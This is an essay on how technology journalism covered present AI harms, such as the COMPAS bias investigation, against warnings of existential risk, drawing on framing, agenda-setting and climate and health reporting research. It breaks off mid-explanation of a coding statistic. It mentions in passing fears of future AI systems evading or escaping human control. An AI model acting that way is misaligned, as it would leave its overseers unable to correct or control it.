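# How technology journalism framed near-term and long-term AI risk, 2014 to 2026

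## The two kinds of AI risk and a short history of their coverage

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs to do things for which people need intelligence, such as recognising a face, assessing a loan application or writing an essay. Since about 2014, journalists covering the dangers of AI have reported both the harm done by systems already in use and warnings that more capable systems could one day escape human control or kill everyone. With limited space and staff, editors have had to choose how much of each to cover. Some observers say the press put present harms first and treated the warnings as science fiction, while many critics of the AI industry say predictions of catastrophe took the headlines and the people AI was already hurting got little attention. Neither claim is settled, and each may be right about some outlets in some years.

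Technology journalism here includes the work of technology desks and gadget sites, general newspapers and magazines, news agencies, broadcasters, and the news and editorial pages of science journals such as *Nature*. A narrower definition would miss the best-known story about biased software, which came from a nonprofit investigative newsroom, and the best-known warning of extinction, which came from a broadcaster. Outlets also rewrite and republish each other's stories. At an MIT event in October 2014, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, compared AI to a demon, and the Washington Post reported it. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote up the Post's report for Time, and Fortune then republished Time's piece. Anyone who counts coverage has to decide whether to count these as one story or three.

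### Present harms, long-term risk and existential risk

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance, deepfakes (fabricated pictures or recordings of real people) and lost work. The model for reporting them is *Machine Bias*, which the American newsroom ProPublica published on 23 May 2016. It examined COMPAS, a Northpointe program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Judges in several states saw such scores at sentencing.

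The reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They checked who faced new charges within two years, the benchmark the program's makers used. Only 20 percent of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes did so. For crimes of all kinds, 61 percent of those it rated likely to reoffend were arrested again. It made mistakes about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but it more often overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 44.9 percent of black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants higher risk. Among people who did, it had rated 47.7 percent of white defendants and 28.0 percent of black defendants lower risk. Differences in criminal history, age and gender did not explain the gap.

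ProPublica illustrated these figures with individual cases. Brisha Borden, a black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, a white man with armed robbery convictions who had shoplifted tools of about the same value, scored 3 and later went to prison for a warehouse burglary. In Wisconsin, a judge who had seen Paul Zilly's high score threw out a plea deal and sentenced him to two years in prison for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The judge later cut the term to 18 months and, in a rare on-the-record account of how software affected a decision, said he would probably have given that sentence originally if he had not had the score.

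Engadget's *Violent crime prediction algorithms are racially biased* (2016) reported ProPublica's findings to technology readers on the day they came out. Readers can check most of the findings, because they concern an identifiable company's product and rest on court records and a count of who reoffended. Northpointe, the product's maker, rejected both the analysis and the claims ProPublica drew from it. Later in 2016, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot both indicate the same risk in each group and have the same error rates for both. The errors ProPublica found were uneven, but how far they amount to bias depends on which definition of fairness one uses.

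Long-term risk is harm expected from AI more capable than today's, above all the loss of human control. The term refers to the type of risk, not to when the harm might occur. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press story by Kaitlyn Huamani published by ABC News, covers this kind of risk. It reports where the heads of the big AI companies stood on jointly slowing development, as alarm grew about systems that evade control.

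Existential risk is the gravest long-term risk. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reserves the term for human extinction because most of the public argument is about extinction. Bostrom's broader definition suits news coverage better, because some warnings describe humanity surviving but no longer making any important decisions.

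The classic news example is the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, from 2 December 2014. Asked about the new software that helped him speak, Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He reasoned that such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held people back. The BBC contrasted his view with that of Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for a decently long time. The article has less evidence behind it than the Florida investigation. It offers one eminent man's judgement and one practitioner's reply, with nothing for a reporter to count, partly because nobody can audit a machine that does not exist.

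### Why people dispute the labels

The two kinds of AI risk are hard to separate. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers who used the terms "near-term" and "long-term" were mixing up four matters: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. A risk can be near-term in one of these respects and long-term in another. Biased court software is already in use, but the inequality it feeds could last for generations. Swoboda and colleagues recount how, in 2022, researchers turned a program for designing medicines into one that generated thousands of potential chemical weapons. The technology already existed and the potential harm was extreme, but the harm had not happened.

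Unclear use of the labels "near-term" and "long-term" leads to confused arguments about AI risk. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and tractable the problem is today.

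Some risks called "long-term" are also forecast to arrive soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, described superhuman AI as likely by 2027, so it is "long-term" only in the type of risk it covers. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) classifies that forecast as a "speculative" risk, and jobs, bias and concentrated power as "observable" ones. But "speculative" can mean that nobody has seen the harm yet, which is true of every future harm, or that there is little reason to expect it, which is disputed. In 2014, job losses could have been called speculative too. The BBC's Hawking story listed the swift destruction of millions of jobs as a short-term concern and the existential threat Musk warned of as a longer-term one, but both were forecasts at the time.

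Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, tried to get round this with a chart of likelihood against impact, like those companies use to manage risk. They put runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They call these placements hypothetical, and someone who thinks loss of control is fairly likely would place runaway AI differently. They also concede that choosing which risks to dwell on is partly political, because it favours some people's point of view over others'. Editors make a similar choice when they decide which risks to cover.

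### Frames and agendas

In communication research, a frame is the selection and emphasis of certain aspects of an issue in a news story. In the standard account, Entman's *Framing* (1993), a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a given text may do only some of these. Entman illustrates the power of wording with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described a programme as saving 200 of them, 72 percent of subjects chose it over a gamble. When they described the same programme as letting 400 die, 22 percent did.

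News coverage in September 2026 framed a single event in two ways. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. In Huamani's story, the problem is AI that could get out of control, and the remedies include coordination between governments and outside evaluators with offices and laptops inside the companies. EconoTimes republished *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* from The Conversation under a headline that presented the slowdown as either "a safety pause" or "a strategic retreat", which makes the companies' motives the problem. Without either article having to say anything false, Huamani's readers will want to know about rogue machines, while readers who start from the EconoTimes headline will want to know about rivals and profits.

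Entman notes that writers make an idea stand out by tying it to familiar cultural symbols. For example, AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared Hawking's scenario to the "Terminator" films.

Agenda-setting is the way the amount and prominence of news coverage affect which issues people and politicians think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald L. Shaw conducted the first empirical study of it in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential election. The issues voters named as most important closely matched those in the previous month's news. Researchers now commonly rank issues by coverage and by public concern, then correlate the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. McCombs reports in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* that the vast majority of these correlations are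 +0.50 or higher. Correlation alone cannot rule out that editors follow their readers, but McCombs also cites controlled experiments.

The effect has limits. Relentless coverage of the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal failed to convince Americans that the scandal was relevant to how well the president governed. McCombs finds the strongest effects among people who consider a subject relevant and feel unsure about it. For newspapers, the correlation was +0.68 in that group and +0.29 among people with little need for guidance. Many readers probably feel this way about AI, though this is an inference that McCombs did not measure.

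McCombs also distinguishes how much attention an issue gets from which aspects of it are emphasized. The distinction matters for AI because heavy coverage could move it up the list of public concerns without determining whether people think of court software or extinction when they hear the term.

### Three versions of the distraction hypothesis

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) gave the name "distraction hypothesis" to the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. People who make this claim often do not specify whether they mean the attention of readers, newsrooms or governments, and evidence about one of these settles little about the others.

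The claim about readers is that someone who reads about extinction then worries less about bias or lost jobs. An experiment can test this fairly directly by assigning people at random to different headlines and comparing their worries afterwards. Hoes and Gilardi did this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Such an experiment cannot reproduce years of coverage, and it does not study editors.

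The claim about news space is that stories about doom push out stories about present harms. Testing it requires content analysis, which means counting features of a sample of stories by fixed written rules. The sample must cover a long enough period to show whether one subject rises as the other falls. The result can depend on whether researchers measure the share of stories or the number. Suppose an outlet runs 100 AI stories one year, 60 of them on present harms, and 300 the next, 120 of them on present harms. The share on present harms has dropped from 60 to 40 percent, while the number has doubled. Whether that counts as crowding out depends on whether one thinks a reader's attention grows with the coverage. Even a fall in both would not prove that doom stories were the cause, since a big product launch can change the whole mix of stories at once.

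Applied to policy, the claim is that lawmakers spend their time on hypothetical catastrophes and neglect existing damage. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made it in Scientific American in 2023, accusing company laboratories of publishing research that would "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Testing the claim requires evidence from bills, budgets, summit programmes and officials themselves. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, ask whether politicians in fact concentrate on future AI, whether talk of existential risk caused this, and whether it takes anything away from present harms. A yes to the first question is not enough, because attention need not be a fixed sum. Alarm about future systems might also bring more scrutiny to current ones, though Swoboda and colleagues allow for some trade-offs.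 Voters could also go on caring most about bias and jobs while a summit spent two days on extinction, in which case the hypothesis would fail for readers but might still hold for governments.

### Chronology

- 24 October 2014: Musk told an MIT conference that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", in remarks that Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) recorded.
- 2 December 2014: The BBC published Hawking's warning.
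- 23 May 2016: ProPublica published "Machine Bias".
- October 2016: Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that AI research had a "blind spot", an early case, as Hoes and Gilardi see it, of the worry that misguided fears divert resources.
- March 2018: The Observer and The New York Times revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used the data of tens of millions of Facebook users for political profiling.
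- December 2020: Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models; she said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- March 2023: An open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.
- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, announced that he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers.
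- 30 May 2023: Leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that set the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
- June 2023: A *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks already.
- November 2023: The British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with an emphasis on existential risk.
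- September 2026: After the resignation of a leading Anthropic researcher, which TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* treats as the trigger, Amodei called for a slowdown, Sam Altman of OpenAI supported slower development and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated one.

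## What climate and health reporting teach about ranking risks

Newsrooms were ranking other risks long before they had to rank those of AI. For years climate change, like advanced AI, was a danger that scientists warned of and most readers could not see. Disease and accidents, by contrast, kill people every day in numbers anyone can look up. Researchers have studied press coverage of both kinds of danger since the 1970s. Their findings suggest what to expect from AI coverage, though most of them depend on a measure of risk that does not exist for AI.

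### False balance

False balance means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion is not equally divided. The best-known measurement of it is Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004). They searched four leading American newspapers (the Los Angeles Times, New York Times, Wall Street Journal and Washington Post) for "global warming" and found 3,543 news articles from 1988 to 2002. They sampled every sixth article, for a total of 636, and excluded editorials, letters and opinion columns. They then classified how each article treated the questions of whether humans were warming the planet and what to do about it.

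Of the 340 articles that dealt with causes, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to human influence and to the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35 percent reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which came closest to the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body. About 6 percent gave only the case for human influence, and another 6 percent mainly cast doubt on it. Of the 367 articles that dealt with what to do, 78 percent gave equal attention to cautious, voluntary steps and to urgent, compulsory ones.

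In 1988 and 1989 most coverage of climate change stressed human influence. That changed in 1990, when a small group of sceptical scientists became regular sources and politicians overtook scientists as the people reporters quoted most. In 1998 the New York Times reported on a leaked plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups to spend $600,000 on media relations. One of the plan's measures of success was the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. Reporters thought quoting both sides was fair, and the industry had learned how to benefit from it.

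The 78 percent figure is weaker evidence than the 53 percent figure. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, accepts that reporters mishandled the science but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff's paper confuses what science says with what ought to be done. Boykoff and Boykoff judged coverage of action against scientists' declarations and the UN climate treaty. But whether emission limits should be compulsory depends on costs and values as well as physics, so a newspaper that prints a range of views on the question may be doing its job.

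False balance about climate science seems to mislead people. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022) reports research in which such coverage led audiences to doubt the scientific consensus.

False balance has also become much rarer. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) counted again in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, using 17 newspapers in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand from 2005 to 2019. They read 4,856 articles and excluded 2,194 that took no view on causes. Of the remaining 2,662, 2,397, or 90 percent, treated humans as the main cause of climate change. Only 150 showed false balance, and 113 denied or played down the human role. The share treating humans as the main cause was lowest in 2010, at 82 percent, just after hackers released emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia,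 and highest in 2015, at 96 percent. It also varied by newspaper, from 97 percent at the Toronto Star to 71 percent at Canada's National Post.

The share of balanced articles fell from 53 percent in the first study to about 6 percent in the second. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second study covered more countries and included letters and editorials, but the drop is too large for those differences to explain much of it. McAllister and colleagues complain that other researchers still cite the 2004 paper, which had collected 808 citations since 2016, as if it described the present. They also warn that opponents of climate policy have moved from denying the science to arguing for delay, a shift that a count of articles about causes will miss.

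The climate findings suggest that AI reporters who lack the time or knowledge to check a warning will find someone to contradict it and stop there. The BBC did roughly this in 2014 when it set Rollo Carpenter against Stephen Hawking. The climate findings also suggest that this habit can fade within a couple of decades, as reporters learn the subject and experts come to agree.

The charge of false balance held for climate coverage because researchers had measured expert opinion and found that 97 percent of relevant scientists agreed that humans contribute to climate change. Experts on AI are divided. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Pairing a worried researcher with an unworried one would therefore represent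 that field fairly well, which quoting only one of them would not do.

A second, less noticed difference is that the climate consensus was about the cause of warming that thermometers had already recorded, while the AI dispute is about a forecast. The nearest AI equivalent to the climate question is a claim about a product in use, such as ProPublica's finding on the COMPAS scores, and even there the two sides turned out to be using different definitions of fairness. The commercial interests also differ, since oil companies all wanted more doubt in the papers, whereas in September 2026 the heads of AI companies were arguing in public about whether to slow down.

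### Cycles of attention

Balance is about what goes into a story once an editor has decided to run it. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, asked how long the public stays interested in a problem at all. Downs thought that attention to most American domestic problems rose and fell in a regular cycle, which reflected the public's boredom more than any change in the problem itself. The cycle has five stages:

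1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic event wakes the public up, and people believe that society can fix the problem fairly quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** People find out that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from the cause. Cars make smog, but millions of people want to drive.
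4. **Decline of interest.** Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and push the thought away, and some get bored. Meanwhile another problem reaches its own second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue stays in the background, with occasional revivals. It still gets more attention than it did before the cycle, partly because the agencies that politicians created at the peak tend to survive.

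Downs thought only some problems went through this, generally those with three features. First, only a minority of people suffer from the problem, usually less than 15 percent of the population. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting to watch, or no longer is. Downs gives the example of urban riots, which kept attention on their causes only while they were on television every night.

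Biased court software has all three of the features Downs describes. Few people are defendants, the courts and vendors find the scores useful, and error rates provide no dramatic footage. Downs's account therefore predicts that an investigation like ProPublica's will bring a burst of coverage that fades whether or not anyone fixes the software. Job losses could stay in the news longer if they affected enough people. Extinction does not fit the account because it has hurt nobody so far, would hurt everyone, and is a dramatic subject. If coverage of it declines, the more likely reason is that reporters run out of events to connect it to.

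Britain's AI Safety Institute looks like a good example of the fifth stage. The government set it up around the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023, and it was still running, renamed the AI Security Institute, long after the summit had dropped out of the news.

On the whole, though, the analogy with AI is loose. Downs described problems that stay much the same while public interest in them comes and goes. AI systems change every few months, and each release gives editors a reason to return to the subject. Even climate change has stopped following the pattern. *Communicating Climate Change* describes a relatively sustained rise in world newspaper coverage from 2014 to 2021, with one large dip during the COVID-19 pandemic. Since Downs offered the environment as a test of the theory, this rise counts against it. Critics also say that Downs neglected how linked issues can raise or suppress each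 other, and people want to know whether the two kinds of AI risk do this.

### Whether people run out of worry

The pandemic dip gave researchers a chance to test the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, a close relative of the distraction hypothesis that the psychologist Elke Weber developed in the 1990s. Under Weber's hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat means less about others. Early studies seemed to support it, because concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008.

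*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the main pandemic study, followed six cities in the United States, Italy and China from December 2019 to August 2020. It used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When news coverage of COVID-19 rose, coverage of climate change and terrorism fell, while coverage of the economy and unemployment rose. But people who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change as well.

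The published study, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), reached the same result on climate change and confirmed it with a large American sample. It found signs of a finite pool of *attention* but little evidence for a finite pool of worry. Seeing the two threats as related only partly explained why people worried about both.

*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, people's view of how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, its seriousness "for you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 percent chose climate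 change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent before March 2020 to 0.064 percent after.

The paper notes a possible confounder. Between the two surveys, Britain also had school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and news of Australian wildfires, which could have raised concern about climate change while the virus lowered it. The paper considers this unlikely, because few respondents had taken part in the protests and hearing about such events was not associated with any change in concern. It suggests instead that by 2020 climate change had become a permanent worry for many people, which it had not been in 2008.

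Other research is less clear. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* found that the subject lost prominence during the pandemic, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, cites work in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts. The review calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) suggests that people in an emergency may rationally decide to give a chronic hazard lower priority for a while. In a survey, that would look the same as having no worry left.

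These results make the distraction hypothesis more plausible for news space than for readers' concerns. Stories about extinction could take room from stories about bias without making anyone care less about bias, and the headline experiment by Hoes and Gilardi also suggests that readers' concern doesn't shift in this way. But the comparison with the pandemic has two problems. No AI warning has closed schools as the pandemic did, so AI warnings might be too small a scare to displace other news. The two kinds of AI risk may also be more like COVID-19 and unemployment, which rose together in the news, than like COVID-19 and terrorism. A newspaper that hires an AI reporter because of the extinction warnings may publish more stories about facial recognition. But if it has room for only one AI story that day, it may run Elon Musk's warnings instead. The pandemic studies cannot show which of these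 happens more often.

### Dire messages and distant threats

Readers may also notice a frightening story but refuse to believe it. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave students an article about global warming that ended either with catastrophe or with possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly that the world is just, the catastrophic ending increased scepticism about global warming and the hopeful one reduced it. Feinberg and Willer suggest that the thought of innocent people suffering on such a scale contradicts the belief in a just world, and that some people reject global warming to keep that belief. The samples were small, with fewer than 100 students in the first experiment.

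In a far larger test, published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues compared 11 ways of communicating about climate change among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Messages designed to provoke negative emotions increased willingness to share information the most, by 12.1 percent. Messages that made climate change feel closer increased belief the most, but by only 2.3 percent. None of the 11 got people to put more effort into a dull task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less.

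If AI is similar, headlines about doom will spread well but change little, while stories about harm close to home will be slightly more convincing. But there is reason to expect larger effects for AI, because most people have heard about climate change for decades and made up their minds, while fewer have settled views about AI. McCombs found that the press has most influence on people who are unsure. It is also unclear which AI harms count as "distant". A harm that forecasters expect within two years is closer in time than most of the damage that climate campaigners warn of, but a reader who has never seen a machine disobey anyone may find that harm harder to imagine than a flood.

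### Causes of death and their share of the news

Health reporting offers a count of the harm, which climate reporting does not. In *Relative risk in the news media*, Frost, Frank and Maibach (1997) compared the share of text about mortality that American national print media gave each leading cause of death with that cause's share of deaths over a year. Tobacco got 23 percent of its "expected copy", the amount of text it would have received if coverage had matched its share of deaths. For every cause they tested, the amount of text was significantly out of proportion to the deaths.

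*Perceptions of control over different causes of death* gives figures from a comparison by Hannah Ritchie and Max Roser of Our World in Data, a research website. Heart disease caused about a third of American deaths but got 2 to 3 percent of the coverage of causes of death, roughly a thirteenth of its proportional share. Violent deaths were under 3 percent of deaths but got more than two-thirds of the coverage, about 22 times their proportional share. On these figures, a violent death got something like 300 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease.

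A 2025 comparison by Our World in Data found much the same in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer made up 56 percent of the American deaths it considered but got 7 percent of the coverage.

*Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (2020) grouped deaths by underlying cause, such as smoking or poor diet, and searched a large database of national and local media for mentions of each. There was almost no correlation (−0.02) between the ranking by deaths and the ranking by media mentions. Tobacco caused nearly 16 percent of deaths in 2017 but got the fewest mentions, about 169,000 a year. Motor vehicles caused under 1 percent by the paper's count and got about 982,000. But common, slow causes of death can still get heavy coverage. Poor diet, also a major killer, got the most mentions of all, at 1.1 million, perhaps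 because people enjoy reading about food.

These ratios don't show whether newspapers are behaving responsibly, because newspapers are supposed to report what has changed, and heart disease kills about as many people today as it did yesterday. A murder also raises questions about who did it and whether the police will catch them. But the ratios are worrying if readers use the news to judge what is likely to kill them. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* found that people in Britain underestimated deaths from common causes and overestimated deaths from rarer ones, and suggested media coverage as one possible explanation.

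If AI coverage follows the same pattern, rare and dramatic events will get plenty of attention and routine damage will get little. This distinction doesn't match the one between present harms and long-term risks, because present harms can be dramatic or routine. A deepfake of a film star or a fatal crash by a driverless car is a present harm and makes a good story. Ten thousand people getting slightly worse loan offers is also a present harm, but it would be unlikely to make the front page. Heavy coverage of present harms would therefore not show that newspapers covered the most damaging ones.

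Nobody can calculate the ratio of coverage to harm for AI, because there is no adequate count of the harm. Doctors record deaths from heart disease on death certificates, but no official records each person whom a program has wrongly turned down for a job. The AI Incident Database, a public list of harms and near misses, relies heavily on news reports, so comparing it with news coverage would partly mean comparing the news with itself. Long-term risk is even harder to assess this way. Human extinction has caused no deaths so far, so any coverage of it would count as excessive, as would any coverage of nuclear war since 1945. One could count expected deaths instead, as people do when they argue that a small chance of an enormous loss deserves attention, but the result would depend on a probability that nobody has measured.

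### How a small event becomes a large one

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) examines why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public concern. Drawing on communications theory, it describes news of a hazard as a signal that travels through "amplification stations", which include the scientists who assess the hazard, government agencies, the news media, activist groups and people's friends. Each station can strengthen or weaken the signal before passing it on.

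They proposed seven steps. People filter the information that reaches them, since they cannot take in all of it. They decode what is left and draw conclusions from it using mental shortcuts. They attach values to those conclusions and check their understanding with people around them. They form an intention either to tolerate the risk or to do something about it, and finally they act, alone or in groups. Their actions have further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new regulations. Other people react to those, and the effects spread further.

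The paper's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The paper describes deaths from the radiation as unlikely, but the accident devastated the company that ran the plant and led to stricter regulation and reduced operation of reactors around the world. In a smaller example, Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria. Rival French producers were pleased until worldwide sales of the cheese, including their own, fell by more than 25 percent.

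How far a signal grows depends on how much information there is, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolises. Quantity matters even when the content is balanced, because repeated stories keep attention on the danger and reassurance may not cancel out fear. Disputes between experts tend to make people more worried, since they suggest nobody understands the hazard. If so, the long public quarrel between researchers who study bias and researchers who study extinction may have made readers more uneasy about AI in general, though neither group intended this.

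How people respond then depends on mental shortcuts, values, loyalty to social groups, the stigma attached to places or technologies, and what Kasperson and colleagues call signal value. A train crash that kills many people may cause little stir beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause alarm because it suggests that worse is coming. Kasperson and colleagues also count the resignation of officials on grounds of conscience as an event with high signal value, because the public may gather from it that "the managers are concealing the risks". Some of the biggest AI stories fit this pattern fairly well. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 and the resignation at Anthropic that preceded the argument over a slowdown in 2026 injured nobody, but reporters treated both as signs of what insiders knew.

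The framework also covers the opposite case, in which a serious hazard gets too little notice. Kasperson and colleagues give smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as examples. The AI equivalents would be harms so ordinary that people no longer attribute them to AI, such as the same errors recurring in a benefits system.

Some of the filtering happens before journalists hear about a risk. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing the pesticide ethylene dibromide. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was anxious about their contamination, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were also a significant source of exposure. So from the beginning, reporters heard about food and water but not about the air. AI laboratories and charities may steer reporters in the same way through what they choose to study, and a researcher who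 only counted published stories would attribute the whole effect to editors.

A later paper with almost the same title, *Social amplification of risk*, tested the idea on 128 hazard events. It concluded that amplification substantially shaped the events' social and economic effects, but was itself systematically related to the characteristics of the risks. This is some evidence against the view that the media can create panic about anything.

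The framework is better at describing how alarm spreads than at judging whether there is too much of it. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts, but their examples rely on expert assessments that make the reaction look disproportionate. Experts do not agree on such an assessment for loss of control over AI. The examples also involve businesses that suffered from the publicity, such as Swiss cheesemakers, who did not issue the warnings themselves. By contrast, the heads of several AI companies have signed or issued warnings about their own products, and their companies went on attracting investment.

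### Flu and the coronavirus in early 2020

In early 2020 many American news outlets openly ranked a present harm above an uncertain one. In late January BuzzFeed News ran the headline "Don't Worry About The Coronavirus. Worry About The Flu." On 1 February the Washington Post called flu "a much bigger threat than coronavirus, for now". The new virus killed roughly 350,000 people in the United States that year, more than ten times as many as flu killed in the 2019–20 season.

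The stories were right by the figures available at the time. By the start of February, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that flu had made at least 19 million Americans ill that season and killed at least 10,000. The coronavirus had caused about 12,000 confirmed cases and 260 deaths worldwide, nearly all in China. The United States had fewer than ten cases and no known deaths.

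But reporters had other information by then. On 20 January Chinese officials had confirmed that the virus passed between people, and three days later they closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. On 24 January *The Lancet* published a description of the first 41 hospital patients, six of whom had died. On 29 January the *New England Journal of Medicine* published an estimate that early cases in Wuhan had doubled about every 7.4 days, with each patient infecting about 2.2 others. The next day the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. Nobody yet knew the death rate, because doctors had missed an unknown number of mild cases.

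People should have worried about the coronavirus's doubling time. If nothing slowed the virus, 12,000 cases would become about 12 million after ten doublings, which would take 74 days. Comparing deaths so far with those from flu, a large problem of a familiar size, left out the possibility that the still small coronavirus outbreak might be growing exponentially.

The stories still have a reasonable defence. The CDC was saying that the immediate risk to the American public was low, and health reporters are usually right to trust it over their own guesses. Readers could protect themselves against flu by getting vaccinated, but there was no vaccine for the new virus. Earlier outbreaks had also frightened people and then stopped. SARS, caused by a related virus, killed fewer than 800 people worldwide in 2003 before health officials contained it. In 2014 American television devoted weeks to Ebola,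 which killed two people in the United States, so reporters who had covered it had good reason to be wary of another such episode.

This defence works better for the Post's headline than for BuzzFeed's. With "for now", the Post acknowledged that the ranking could change. With "Don't worry", BuzzFeed turned a fact about January into advice about the future, which the death counts did not support. Some arguments about AI have the same flaw. AI already harms people and has not escaped anyone's control, but it does not follow that nobody should worry about whether it will escape control in the future.

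The coronavirus was a much easier risk to judge than AI. Epidemiologists could measure how fast the harm itself was growing and compare it with centuries of earlier epidemics. AI researchers can measure how quickly systems improve at tasks, but they disagree about whether that improvement brings loss of control closer. Journalists in 2020 also found out within about six weeks who had been right. Editors today might wait ten years to learn whether they were right to play down a warning about AI or put it on the front page.

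## Counts of news coverage, 2014 to 2022

Several groups of researchers counted what news outlets published about AI in the years before ChatGPT. Their figures can be used to test part of the claim that editors put present harms first, but almost none of the researchers set out to test it, and some left either near-term or long-term risk out of their counts.

### How a content analysis works

Researchers choose outlets, dates and a search term, usually "artificial intelligence". If the search returns more articles than they can read, they draw a sample. They write a codebook, which is a list of questions with fixed answer choices and rules for borderline cases. One question might be whether the article mentions bias, and another whether it stresses benefits or drawbacks. Coders, often graduate students, practise together and then answer the questions separately for each article.

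The choice of search terms and codebook questions strongly affects the results. A search for "AI" will find a story about a phone's AI camera, but a search for "AI" near "ethics" probably won't. If the codebook has no question about a harm, that harm will be missing from the results, however often reporters wrote about it.

Two people reading the same article will sometimes disagree, so researchers give several coders the same batch and measure how well their answers match. The plain percentage of matching answers is misleading for rare subjects, because two lazy coders who answered "no" every time would agree perfectly. The usual remedy is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

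alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

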